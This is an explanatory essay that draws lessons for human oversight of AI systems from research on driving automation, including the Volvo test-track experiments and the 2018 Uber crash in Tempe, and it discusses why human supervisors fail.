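# What handing control back to drivers teaches about human oversight of AI systems

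## What a human supervisor is asked to do, in a car and over an AI system

Under human oversight, an automated system carries out a task while a person monitors it and can correct, override or stop it. In a partly automated car, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes back control when the car gets something wrong. Companies and lawmakers now rely on the same arrangement for artificial intelligence. For example, a recruiter checks an AI system's ranking of job applicants, and a programmer approves the commands a coding assistant is about to run. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

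In all of these, the machine is right nearly all the time. The person may have little to do for hours or weeks, and then their next action matters a great deal. Researchers studied this job in control rooms and cockpits for decades before carmakers gave it to ordinary motorists. Crash reports and court files now record the motorists' failures.

### Who watches and who acts in a partly automated car

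SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard, defines six levels of driving automation, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for supervision.

At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. The driver must watch the road throughout and is responsible for the driving. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, explained in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that a Level 2 driver has to be ready to take over at any time, with or without a warning from the car, for example when something falls off the truck ahead.

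In Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself in set conditions, such as on certain motorways, and the person may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. Wendling added that such a car realistically has to manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation itself before it hands over control, because a person who has been doing something else cannot. If nobody takes over, some Level 3 cars may also perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop, but this is not guaranteed to get the car to safety. Wendling gives the example of a failure on a bridge with no hard shoulder. A Level 4 car has to cope without anyone's help, so the person inside is a passenger.

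At Level 2, the driver has to both detect trouble and deal with it. At Level 3, the car detects trouble but the driver may have to deal with it, and at Level 4 the car does both. Wendling dismissed the marketing term "Level 2-plus". A car that does all the driving but relies on a person to catch its mistakes is a Level 2 car. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, tells consumers that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

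The SAE committee defined the levels by the role each party is designed to have, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. This is sensible for an engineering vocabulary, but it lets a designer assign a person to watch the road without showing that people can do it.

A handover is the passing of control from the automated system to a person, and the takeover is the person's part in it. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) classes this as traded control, in which the person delegates the task, supervises, and occasionally resumes it. In shared control, driver and machine both act on the steering wheel at once. At Level 3, a takeover begins with a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume control. The driver puts down the phone or book, looks up, works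 out what the traffic is doing, and then steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the research, measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. The earlier the car issues the request, the longer the time budget, which is the time the driver has to take over before the system disengages.

Researchers have studied this interval extensively, and De Winter and colleagues cite a survey of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a Level 3 car. At Level 2 there may be no takeover request, so the time starts running when the hazard appears, whether or not the driver has seen it. According to a newsletter post, *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a drive can go from normal to a fatal crash in roughly five or ten seconds, while a driver whose mind has wandered can easily need tens of seconds to understand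 the situation again. These figures are loose, but if they are even roughly right, a driver who has stopped paying attention cannot rely on quick reflexes to avoid a crash.

### Three ways to oversee an AI system

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or its effects. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg described when this person, the overseer, can act at a 2025 expert seminar, reported in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). The overseer may approve each output before it takes effect (a human in the loop) or monitor the system as it runs, with the power to intervene or stop it (a human on the loop). The overseer may also examine the finished result, for instance after an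 applicant has contested a decision. Lauber-Rönsberg noted that the oversight duty in the AI Act is narrower, since it concerns oversight while the system is in use.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and acts through software tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. Many agents show the user a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before it runs, so approving an AI system's actions has become a common experience. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this makes the user an overseer too, who is supposed to judge whether each step is safe while also trying to get something done. They argue that checking the finished work is no substitute, because an agent's mistakes can be harmful or irreversible by then, and some do not show in the output.

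Monitoring with the power to stop is the closest of the three forms to Level 2 driving. A permission prompt looks more like a takeover request, except that a car at motorway speed can't wait for an answer as the agent can. Reviewing finished work has no real counterpart in driving.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that this arrangement undermines itself. She wrote before any of these products existed and was thinking mainly of chemical plants and similar processes. Her argument begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and the designer has usually given little thought to how a person will manage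 them. The main ones are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and automation removes the practice that maintains it. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. People take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant normally.

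Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of staff would not have.

An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do so and has to decide on minimal information. Psychologists now call this knowledge situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening around the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. De Winter and colleagues illustrate it with a parked sports car. An aware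 driver sees that the car's front wheel is turned, understands that it may pull out, and expects to have to brake.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was beyond human ability, though it might seem the easier half of the job. Citing laboratory research from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. People become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

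Bainbridge's most serious objection is to telling an operator to check a computer's decisions, which she called an impossible task. The owner of a plant installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than the operator, so the operator cannot follow them in real time. At most, the operator can ask whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the owner found inadequate.

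She recommended that a process stop automatically where stopping it is simple and cheap. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. An operator can handle slower failures, provided they practise, either by running the process by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. A system that rarely needs help may therefore need the most spending on training, even if it was bought to save on staff. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a good automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is out of control.

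The evidence for these steps is uneven. De Winter and colleagues found few experiments showing that automation erodes skill, partly because a proper test would have to keep two groups of people on different regimes for a long time. Older laboratory work suggests that people retain continuous skills, such as keeping a model aircraft level, rather well, but forget step-by-step procedures sooner. If so, a driver's steering is less of a worry than an operator's memory of what to do in a rare fault. De Winter and colleagues also cite studies in which automated driving improved situation awareness, apparently because drivers who had a reason to stay attentive could use the attention that steering no longer required. The loss of awareness is therefore a tendency that a driver's motives can reverse.

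People also check a machine less when it has been reliable so far, which is called automation complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it. A complacent driver does not look up, whereas a driver with automation bias may look, see the obstacle and still leave the braking to the car. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to pay attention to other things when a system performs well. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can become a habit, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey named "learned carelessness".

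### Four conditions for effective oversight

Bainbridge explained why oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective only if four conditions are all met. For each condition, the table gives a case where it is missing.

| Condition | A driver who lacks it | An AI overseer who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: some available action would change the outcome | Sees the obstacle when the car is already too close to stop | Rejects a recommendation, but the organisation acts on it anyway |
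| Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation and the remedy | Does not realise that the lane-keeping has switched off | Sees a loan applicant's risk score but none of the records behind it |
| Self-control: the person can choose the right action and carry it out | Falls into a daydream after an hour of empty motorway | Is too exhausted late in a shift to take in the text of a permission prompt |
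| Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk | Hangs a weight on the steering wheel to defeat the attention check | Marks down applicants of one ethnic group whom the system ranked highly |

Epistemic access covers noticing a failure and judging it, and causal power covers acting on it. Self-control is the easiest condition to misread, because the name suggests willpower. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering. That overseer lacks self-control in their sense because of the job. Two members of the group later presented a version with three conditions, which dropped self-control as a separate condition. It seems worth keeping for driving, because it covers the vigilance decrement, which no amount of information or braking power can make up for.

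The conditions are vague about degree. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold open. The list is therefore more useful for explaining why a particular overseer failed than for certifying in advance that one will succeed.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing the risk if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, though they warn against reading this as a legal test. Under the SAE levels, by contrast, the driver keeps the role whatever their actual state. A daydreaming Level 2 driver is still the driver under SAE's definitions, but by the reasoning of Sterz and colleagues may not be morally responsible at that moment. One might well blame the driver for an earlier choice, however, such as picking up a phone.

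### Cars as an argument about AI

In March 2026 a Financial Times column, which ran in Singapore as The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, used a driving experiment to question human control of AI. In the experiment, at Volvo Cars, some people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object on the road. The column also cited motorists who followed their satellite navigation into rivers. It argued that AI works too fast for close supervision, that people trust machines even after a warning not to, and that whoever made the final decision then becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The columnist concluded that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than having no human control. These scattered examples do not show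 how often AI overseers fail. The column also offered some hope, crediting airlines with having learnt to train pilots in how automation fails and to have them fly by hand occasionally.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who had served as senior safety adviser at NHTSA, drew different lessons in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, that AI failures are hard to predict, that statistical guesses cannot replace judgement under uncertainty, that models need constant maintenance, and that stopped cars can block roads and intersections, sometimes for hours. She concluded that regulators need to oversee companies, and did not focus mainly on whether a driver can supervise a car.

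She compared the machines, holding that driving software and language models both guess from past data and so fail in similar ways. That likeness could weaken as the models change. The column's comparison depends instead on the people having similar jobs, which is the likeness that matters for lessons about supervision. A finding from driving applies to an AI overseer only if the cause of the trouble in the car is also present in the AI job: failures so rare that checking feels pointless, a person who has lost track of work they are not doing, or too little time to understand the problem before the harm occurs. A loan officer with a week to review a file can ignore the findings on takeover time, but may still stop checking a system that has been right for months. A programmer who answers permission prompts all day is not waiting half an hour for a rare signal, so the vigilance studies do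 not describe that job, even if the approvals become just as careless.

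## The Volvo test-track experiments, where watchful drivers still crashed

The Volvo Cars study that the Financial Times column cited, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), used three experiments to test whether people can supervise a Level 2 car that drives very well but not perfectly. Each of the 106 participants sat in a Volvo that drove itself for half an hour, and then the researchers put an object in its path.

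### Half an hour of good driving, then an object in the lane

All 106 drivers worked for Volvo Cars, but none developed automated driving or tested cars for a living. Each driver's car followed a robot-controlled lead car around AstaZero, a test track near Gothenburg, at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. Two test leaders rode along, one as a backup safety driver. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around a dummy car or a filled garbage bag in the lane. The driver behind then had about three seconds, or 60 metres, before reaching it. The object had also been visible for a few seconds earlier, in a curve, until the lead car hid it again.

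In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole route, but asked them to supervise it and override it if they felt the need. The car never reminded them to watch the road. More than a third looked away for over eight seconds at a stretch, and the longest glance, at the middle of the steering wheel, lasted nearly 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when the lead car swerved. The Volvo braked automatically, and only one driver steered before it braked.

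The obvious remedy is to make drivers watch the road, as carmakers also try to do in cars on sale. In the second and third experiments, a test leader in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered a warning on the display after a long glance away or a period spent mostly looking elsewhere. Further lapses brought stronger warnings. The researchers also explained the driver's job better. The 16 drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their own responsibility for safety. The 60 in the third had half an hour of training, mostly in a classroom days before the drive. It included a video about an obstacle that the system misses and the driver has to avoid by braking or steering. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel and were reminded if they let go. This time the car neither braked for the object nor warned of it.

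| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Object | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | Short instructions | None | Dummy car | None, as the car braked |
| Second | 16 | Two-page manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 |
| Third | 15 | Training with videos | Eyes | Dummy car | 3 |
| Third | 15 | Training with videos | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 |
| Third | 15 | Training with videos | Eyes and hands | Dummy car | 5 |
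| Third | 15 | Training with videos | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 |

The reminders kept people's eyes on the road. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds, and the five who crashed were all looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments (28%) hit the object.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training but no such requirement. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

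The second experiment also gave drivers an early sign that the car could fail. After 15 minutes, it drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not intervene during the 8 to 18 seconds it took to steer back by itself. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that drivers' trust may have recovered within 15 minutes, or that experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare people for another.

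### Seeing the object and leaving it to the car

In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. "At first I thought, no it might handle this," one of them recalled. A driver in the second experiment had been about to steer around the bag but held back, believing the car would do so. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others.

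Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers were paying attention and saw the object, but wrongly expected the car to deal with it. The researchers compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. The drivers' reliance on the car is also a clear case of automation bias.

So a supervisor has to look, form a correct expectation of what the machine will do, and act in time. An eye camera checks the first of these, and a steering-wheel sensor checks only that the driver's hands are in position to act. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, makes a similar distinction for cars that can talk to their drivers, and notes that looking, understanding, intending to intervene and being able to control the car develop at different rates. In Feng's example, a driver who glances up from a film and tells the car "I'm ready" may only be complying. A programmer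 who reads a dangerous command and approves it, assuming the agent wouldn't propose anything harmful, has also looked without forming the right expectation.

A follow-up study supports this reading. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used videos of the same 76 drivers to time when each one first showed surprise, took hold of the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same point, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. The high-trust drivers then waited longer to steer, with a median response 1.1 seconds before the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. All 21 drivers who crashed had high trust. About half of them never steered, a third never touched the wheel, and none braked.

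Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that watchful drivers crashed because they were waiting for the car to respond. An object in the car's path looks larger as the car approaches. Someone driving manually acts once it grows faster than expected, but someone who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth before acting. By the time it is clear that the car won't respond, there may be no room left to avoid a crash.

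This cannot be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. The high-trust drivers who crashed seemed to notice it later than those who avoided it, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Some of the drivers who crashed had also been less watchful throughout the drive. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined the whole drive for 54 of the participants and linked crashing to three earlier habits: looking at the road ahead too little, staring fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to attention reminders. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. An algorithm that combined all three habits was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. It could in principle warn a driver,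 or switch the system off, well before an object appears, but it would need testing on other people and other roads before a carmaker could rely on it.

The drivers who crashed differed from the rest in attention as well as in what they expected. In the last five seconds of the third experiment, 38% of them glanced away from the road at least once, against 7% of the rest. Looking away does not fully explain the crashes, because almost all the drivers who crashed were looking ahead in the final two seconds. High trust could well cause both the glances away and the failure to act, since a driver who expects the car to cope has less reason to look or act.

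Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on trust is weakened because drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just run over a garbage bag may well give trust as the reason. Another possible explanation is that some drivers looked at the object without perceiving it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed the object before the lead car swerved, even though they had looked at it when it first appeared. Victor and colleagues prefer their own explanation, but say it still needs to be tested.

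### How far the crash rate depends on the set-up

The 28% figure is not an estimate of how many motorists would hit an obstacle on a real road. The drivers knew they were in a study, had test leaders in the car, and met a soft object on a closed track. Some said in interviews that the test was controlled and that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would, though the study cannot show this.

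The automation was partly staged. Pipkorn and colleagues describe the method as "Wizard of Oz", in which people behind the scenes help imitate a system that is not yet a product. Every driver therefore had half an hour of nearly flawless automation, which is useful for an experiment on trust but differs from what an owner would experience. A car that often wobbled or braked for no reason would keep its owner suspicious, while months of smooth driving might build more trust than 30 minutes on a track.

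Each driver also met the object only once, so the result describes how drivers react the first time they are surprised. With only 76 drivers, a standard 95% confidence interval around the crash rate runs from about 19% to 39%, and that range doesn't account for any of the problems above.

The most important gap is that nobody drove the same event manually. Victor and colleagues compared the drivers' glances with a model of ordinary manual driving, but they had no manual comparison for the crashes. Some people driving manually behind another car might also hit a bag that appears three seconds ahead. Most of the supervising drivers avoided it easily, so the event was manageable, but the experiments don't show how many of the 21 crashes the automation caused. Even without a manual comparison, they do show that watching the road, holding the wheel and knowing the rules are not enough to keep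 every driver from crashing.

Outside test tracks, drivers also learn to leave things to the car. *Do you trust me?* reports that after a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when their car made an evasive manoeuvre around a suddenly revealed hazard. The researchers inferred trust from this inaction rather than asking participants about it. But the car was handling the hazard, so leaving it alone was reasonable. In the Volvo experiments, the car seemed just as competent but then did nothing to avoid the hazard.

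### What a takeover request changed

If the drivers crashed because they misjudged who was responsible for avoiding the object, telling them in time should help. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) tested this with the same kind of event. The car first issued a takeover request, drivers switched off the automation and resumed driving, and nobody crashed. They were already driving manually when they met the object, so they had no reason to wait and see whether the car would respond.

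The comparison is encouraging, but the kind of automation changed along with the request. Drivers in the earlier experiments were supervising the car, whereas these drivers were free to do other things before the request because the car took full responsibility for the driving. A warning might work less well for a driver who is supervising.

A car can issue a takeover request only for a problem that it has detected or that was known in advance. The object in the Volvo experiments represented the hazards that a Level 2 system misses, and a car that has missed a garbage bag cannot alert the driver to it. Takeover requests therefore cannot replace a driver's own watchfulness at Level 2. They can make conditional automation safer if the car reliably detects when it is about to reach its limits.

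Drivers may switch the automation off before their full attention has returned to the road. Pipkorn found that for up to 15 seconds after a request to take over, drivers looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving. They had to look at the instruments, find the controls and stop whatever else they were doing.

### Whether drivers lose vigilance

Bainbridge's warning about half an hour of watching concerned the vigilance decrement, in which people become worse at detecting problems the longer they watch. Many of the Volvo drivers had a different problem, because they detected the object but misjudged what the car would do. Better instruction might correct that expectation, at least in some people, but it cannot make monitoring less tedious.

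The evidence from driving is less clear than Bainbridge's account suggests. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, people supervising a Level 2 car did not differ significantly from people driving manually in detecting hazards, but their performance declined more steeply as the drive went on. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events. Lee and colleagues object that pressing a button is not the same as avoiding a collision.

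In a simulator experiment, 48 people drove through city streets, both manually and with hands-off Level 2 automation. Pedestrians approached the road and oncoming cars prepared to turn across it, but only some became a danger. When driving manually, most participants acted before a potential hazard became real, for example while a pedestrian was still walking towards the kerb. With the automation on, they tended to respond only once the hazard was real.

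This study compares automated with manual driving, which the Volvo experiments did not do. Lee and colleagues also told participants that the system could not respond to hazards at all, which makes misplaced trust a less likely explanation. However, they asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, and that alone could make a driver slow to intervene. Owners face weaker pressure of the same kind if turning the system off and on again is a nuisance.

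Supervising may also bring out tiredness that driving masks. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared supervising with driving in people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. Those supervising felt sleepier, involuntarily drifted towards sleep more often, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention.

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* questions how much fatigue automation causes. Its results varied by measure, and automation did not appear to produce the fatigue suggested by online videos and some earlier research when compared with a strong control condition. The paper notes that a video of a sleeping driver does not show whether that person would have fallen asleep in an ordinary car and left the road. The vigilance decrement in drivers seems real, but its size is uncertain and probably depends on how tired the driver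 was at the start.

### How far a car travels during a takeover

A third problem is that drivers who have been doing something else need time to resume driving, even when they know they must act and are willing to. The time they need varies widely. The survey of 129 experiments that De Winter and colleagues cite is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that mean takeover times in that survey ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The newer review, which covers 100 articles, found no single figure for all situations. It also cites records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, where the means for four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

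These are group averages, and Martens and Zhang (2020) stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals can be much slower. Most people respond fairly quickly but a minority take far longer, so a carmaker that designs for the average driver will leave the slower ones without enough time. According to Claims Journal (2017), drivers in one simulated-driving experiment by Eriksson and Stanton took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing urgent was happening. Martens and Zhang add that their own analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well.

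To see what these figures mean on the road, take a car travelling at 120 km/h, which is 33.3 metres per second. Multiplying by the takeover time gives the distance it covers before the driver responds:

| Takeover time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|
| 0.69 s, the shortest mean in the 2019 survey | 23 m |
| 2.72 s, the average of the means | 91 m |
| 19.79 s, the longest mean | 660 m |
| 25.7 s, the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 857 m |

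After the driver's first input, the car still has to slow down or change direction. If it brakes at 5.5 metres per second squared, the limit for automatic braking in the first Volvo experiment, it needs roughly another 100 metres to stop. An average takeover and the stop together cover about 190 metres.

The long times do not show how fast people can take over, because people respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when the system gives them longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* also associates shorter times with not holding a device, not doing a visual task, having already taken over once in the same experiment, and receiving the request by sound or vibration. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. Someone who takes 20 seconds on a quiet motorway may be finishing a sentence in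 a book. That delay is harmless if the car can wait, but it makes an average from calm conditions a poor guide to how people will respond in an emergency.

Even an attentive driver can react too late. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, put 32 people in a simulator and had the Level 2 system steer too wide in a bend and cross into the oncoming lane. The researchers based this failure on road tests of a Volkswagen and a Tesla, in which the warning to take over the steering appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line. None of the 32 drivers kept the car in its lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, whereas the researchers expect 0.6 to 1.2 seconds from someone surprised while driving manually. Part of the delay came from moving their hands back to the wheel.

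Pipkorn and colleagues caution that their result applies only to stationary objects ahead. They suggest that a driver who is already holding the wheel might counter a sudden wrong turn by reflex, so holding the wheel might help more in a steering failure than it did with the garbage bag. In the bend, drivers could not look, judge and reach for the controls in time to keep the car in its lane, so they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

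## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe and the blame placed on its operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to sit behind the wheel and take over if the car failed, had been looking down until about a second before the impact. Unlike the drivers in the Volvo experiments, who met a soft object on a closed track, Vasquez was supervising a prototype on a public road. She was later convicted of a crime for how she supervised the car.

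The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB described Uber's system as Level 4 in intent, since Uber wanted software that could eventually drive a mapped route without human help. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, classes the car as Level 3. But Vasquez, the operator, had the job of a Level 2 driver, because Uber required her to watch the road throughout and catch the car's mistakes.

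### What the car detected

The car, a modified Volvo XC90 travelling at 71 km/h, first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. Over the next four and a half seconds, the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
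| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and so treated it as stationary. Whenever a classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the next lane.

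Uber's software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, whom they met routinely, so it knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. In effect, it left the operators to cover a known gap in the software, a job much like the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described.

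At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, and for such emergencies Uber had programmed a one-second delay called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because the prototype raised false alarms, and it did not want these to trigger violent manoeuvres. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, and it travelled about 19 metres before the delay ended.

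Even then, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

No driver could have responded to that alert in time. Even the shortest average takeover time in the survey by Zhang and colleagues was more than three times the time Vasquez had. The design worked only if the operator had already seen the pedestrian and decided that the car would not avoid a collision.

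### Where the operator was looking

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's face. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her final glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds.

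Records from a video service show that the operator's account streamed a television show for the whole trip. The camera had also recorded her taking a phone from her backpack beforehand and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. The NTSB concluded from this that her personal phone had distracted her.

Vasquez disputed this, though her account changed. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators logged unusual events. The tablet's data show no input from her in the last 19 minutes. According to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She was not watching the road in either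 account, but if the second is true, Uber's own messages distracted her, which would increase the company's share of the blame.

Whether an attentive driver would have saved Herzberg depends on when the driver would have noticed her. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and drivers do not usually scan beyond their lane in a curve. The NTSB calculated that a driver who saw her on leaving the curve would have had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully, while one who saw her as early as the car did would have had 3.5 seconds. It concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

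These times look conservative. At the braking rate the police measured for this car and road, the car could stop from 71 km/h in about 21 metres. It left the curve 74 metres from the point of impact, so the driver had 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, before needing to brake.

The evidence on visibility is less solid. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the car along the road at night could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away, but the officer was travelling at only 8 km/h and knew that someone would be there. The video from the car's cameras suggests poorer visibility, because Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. However, NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that a person could see much further than the video suggests.

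The Volvo experiments also give some reason to doubt that an attentive operator would have avoided the crash, because most of the drivers who crashed in them were looking straight ahead. An operator in Tempe could have watched Herzberg step into the road and still waited for the car to brake. But most people in the Volvo experiments avoided the object, so the NTSB's "likely" seems fair. Vasquez looked up with one second left and had almost no chance of avoiding the crash.

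### Uber's choices before the crash

Volvo had fitted the XC90 with a system that warns of collisions and brakes for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's software switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

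Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system running, varying Herzberg's speed and direction. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 of the simulations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed at which the system was meant to work for pedestrians. But the result has independent support from Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, which recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

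Uber later resolved the incompatibility by changing the frequency of its own radars and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority. When it returned to public roads nine months after the crash, it kept Volvo's system switched on. It had also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 40 km/h.

With the factory braking off, the car depended more on its operator. When Vasquez began her training, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB noted that the second person had been another pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. A driver working alone also had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

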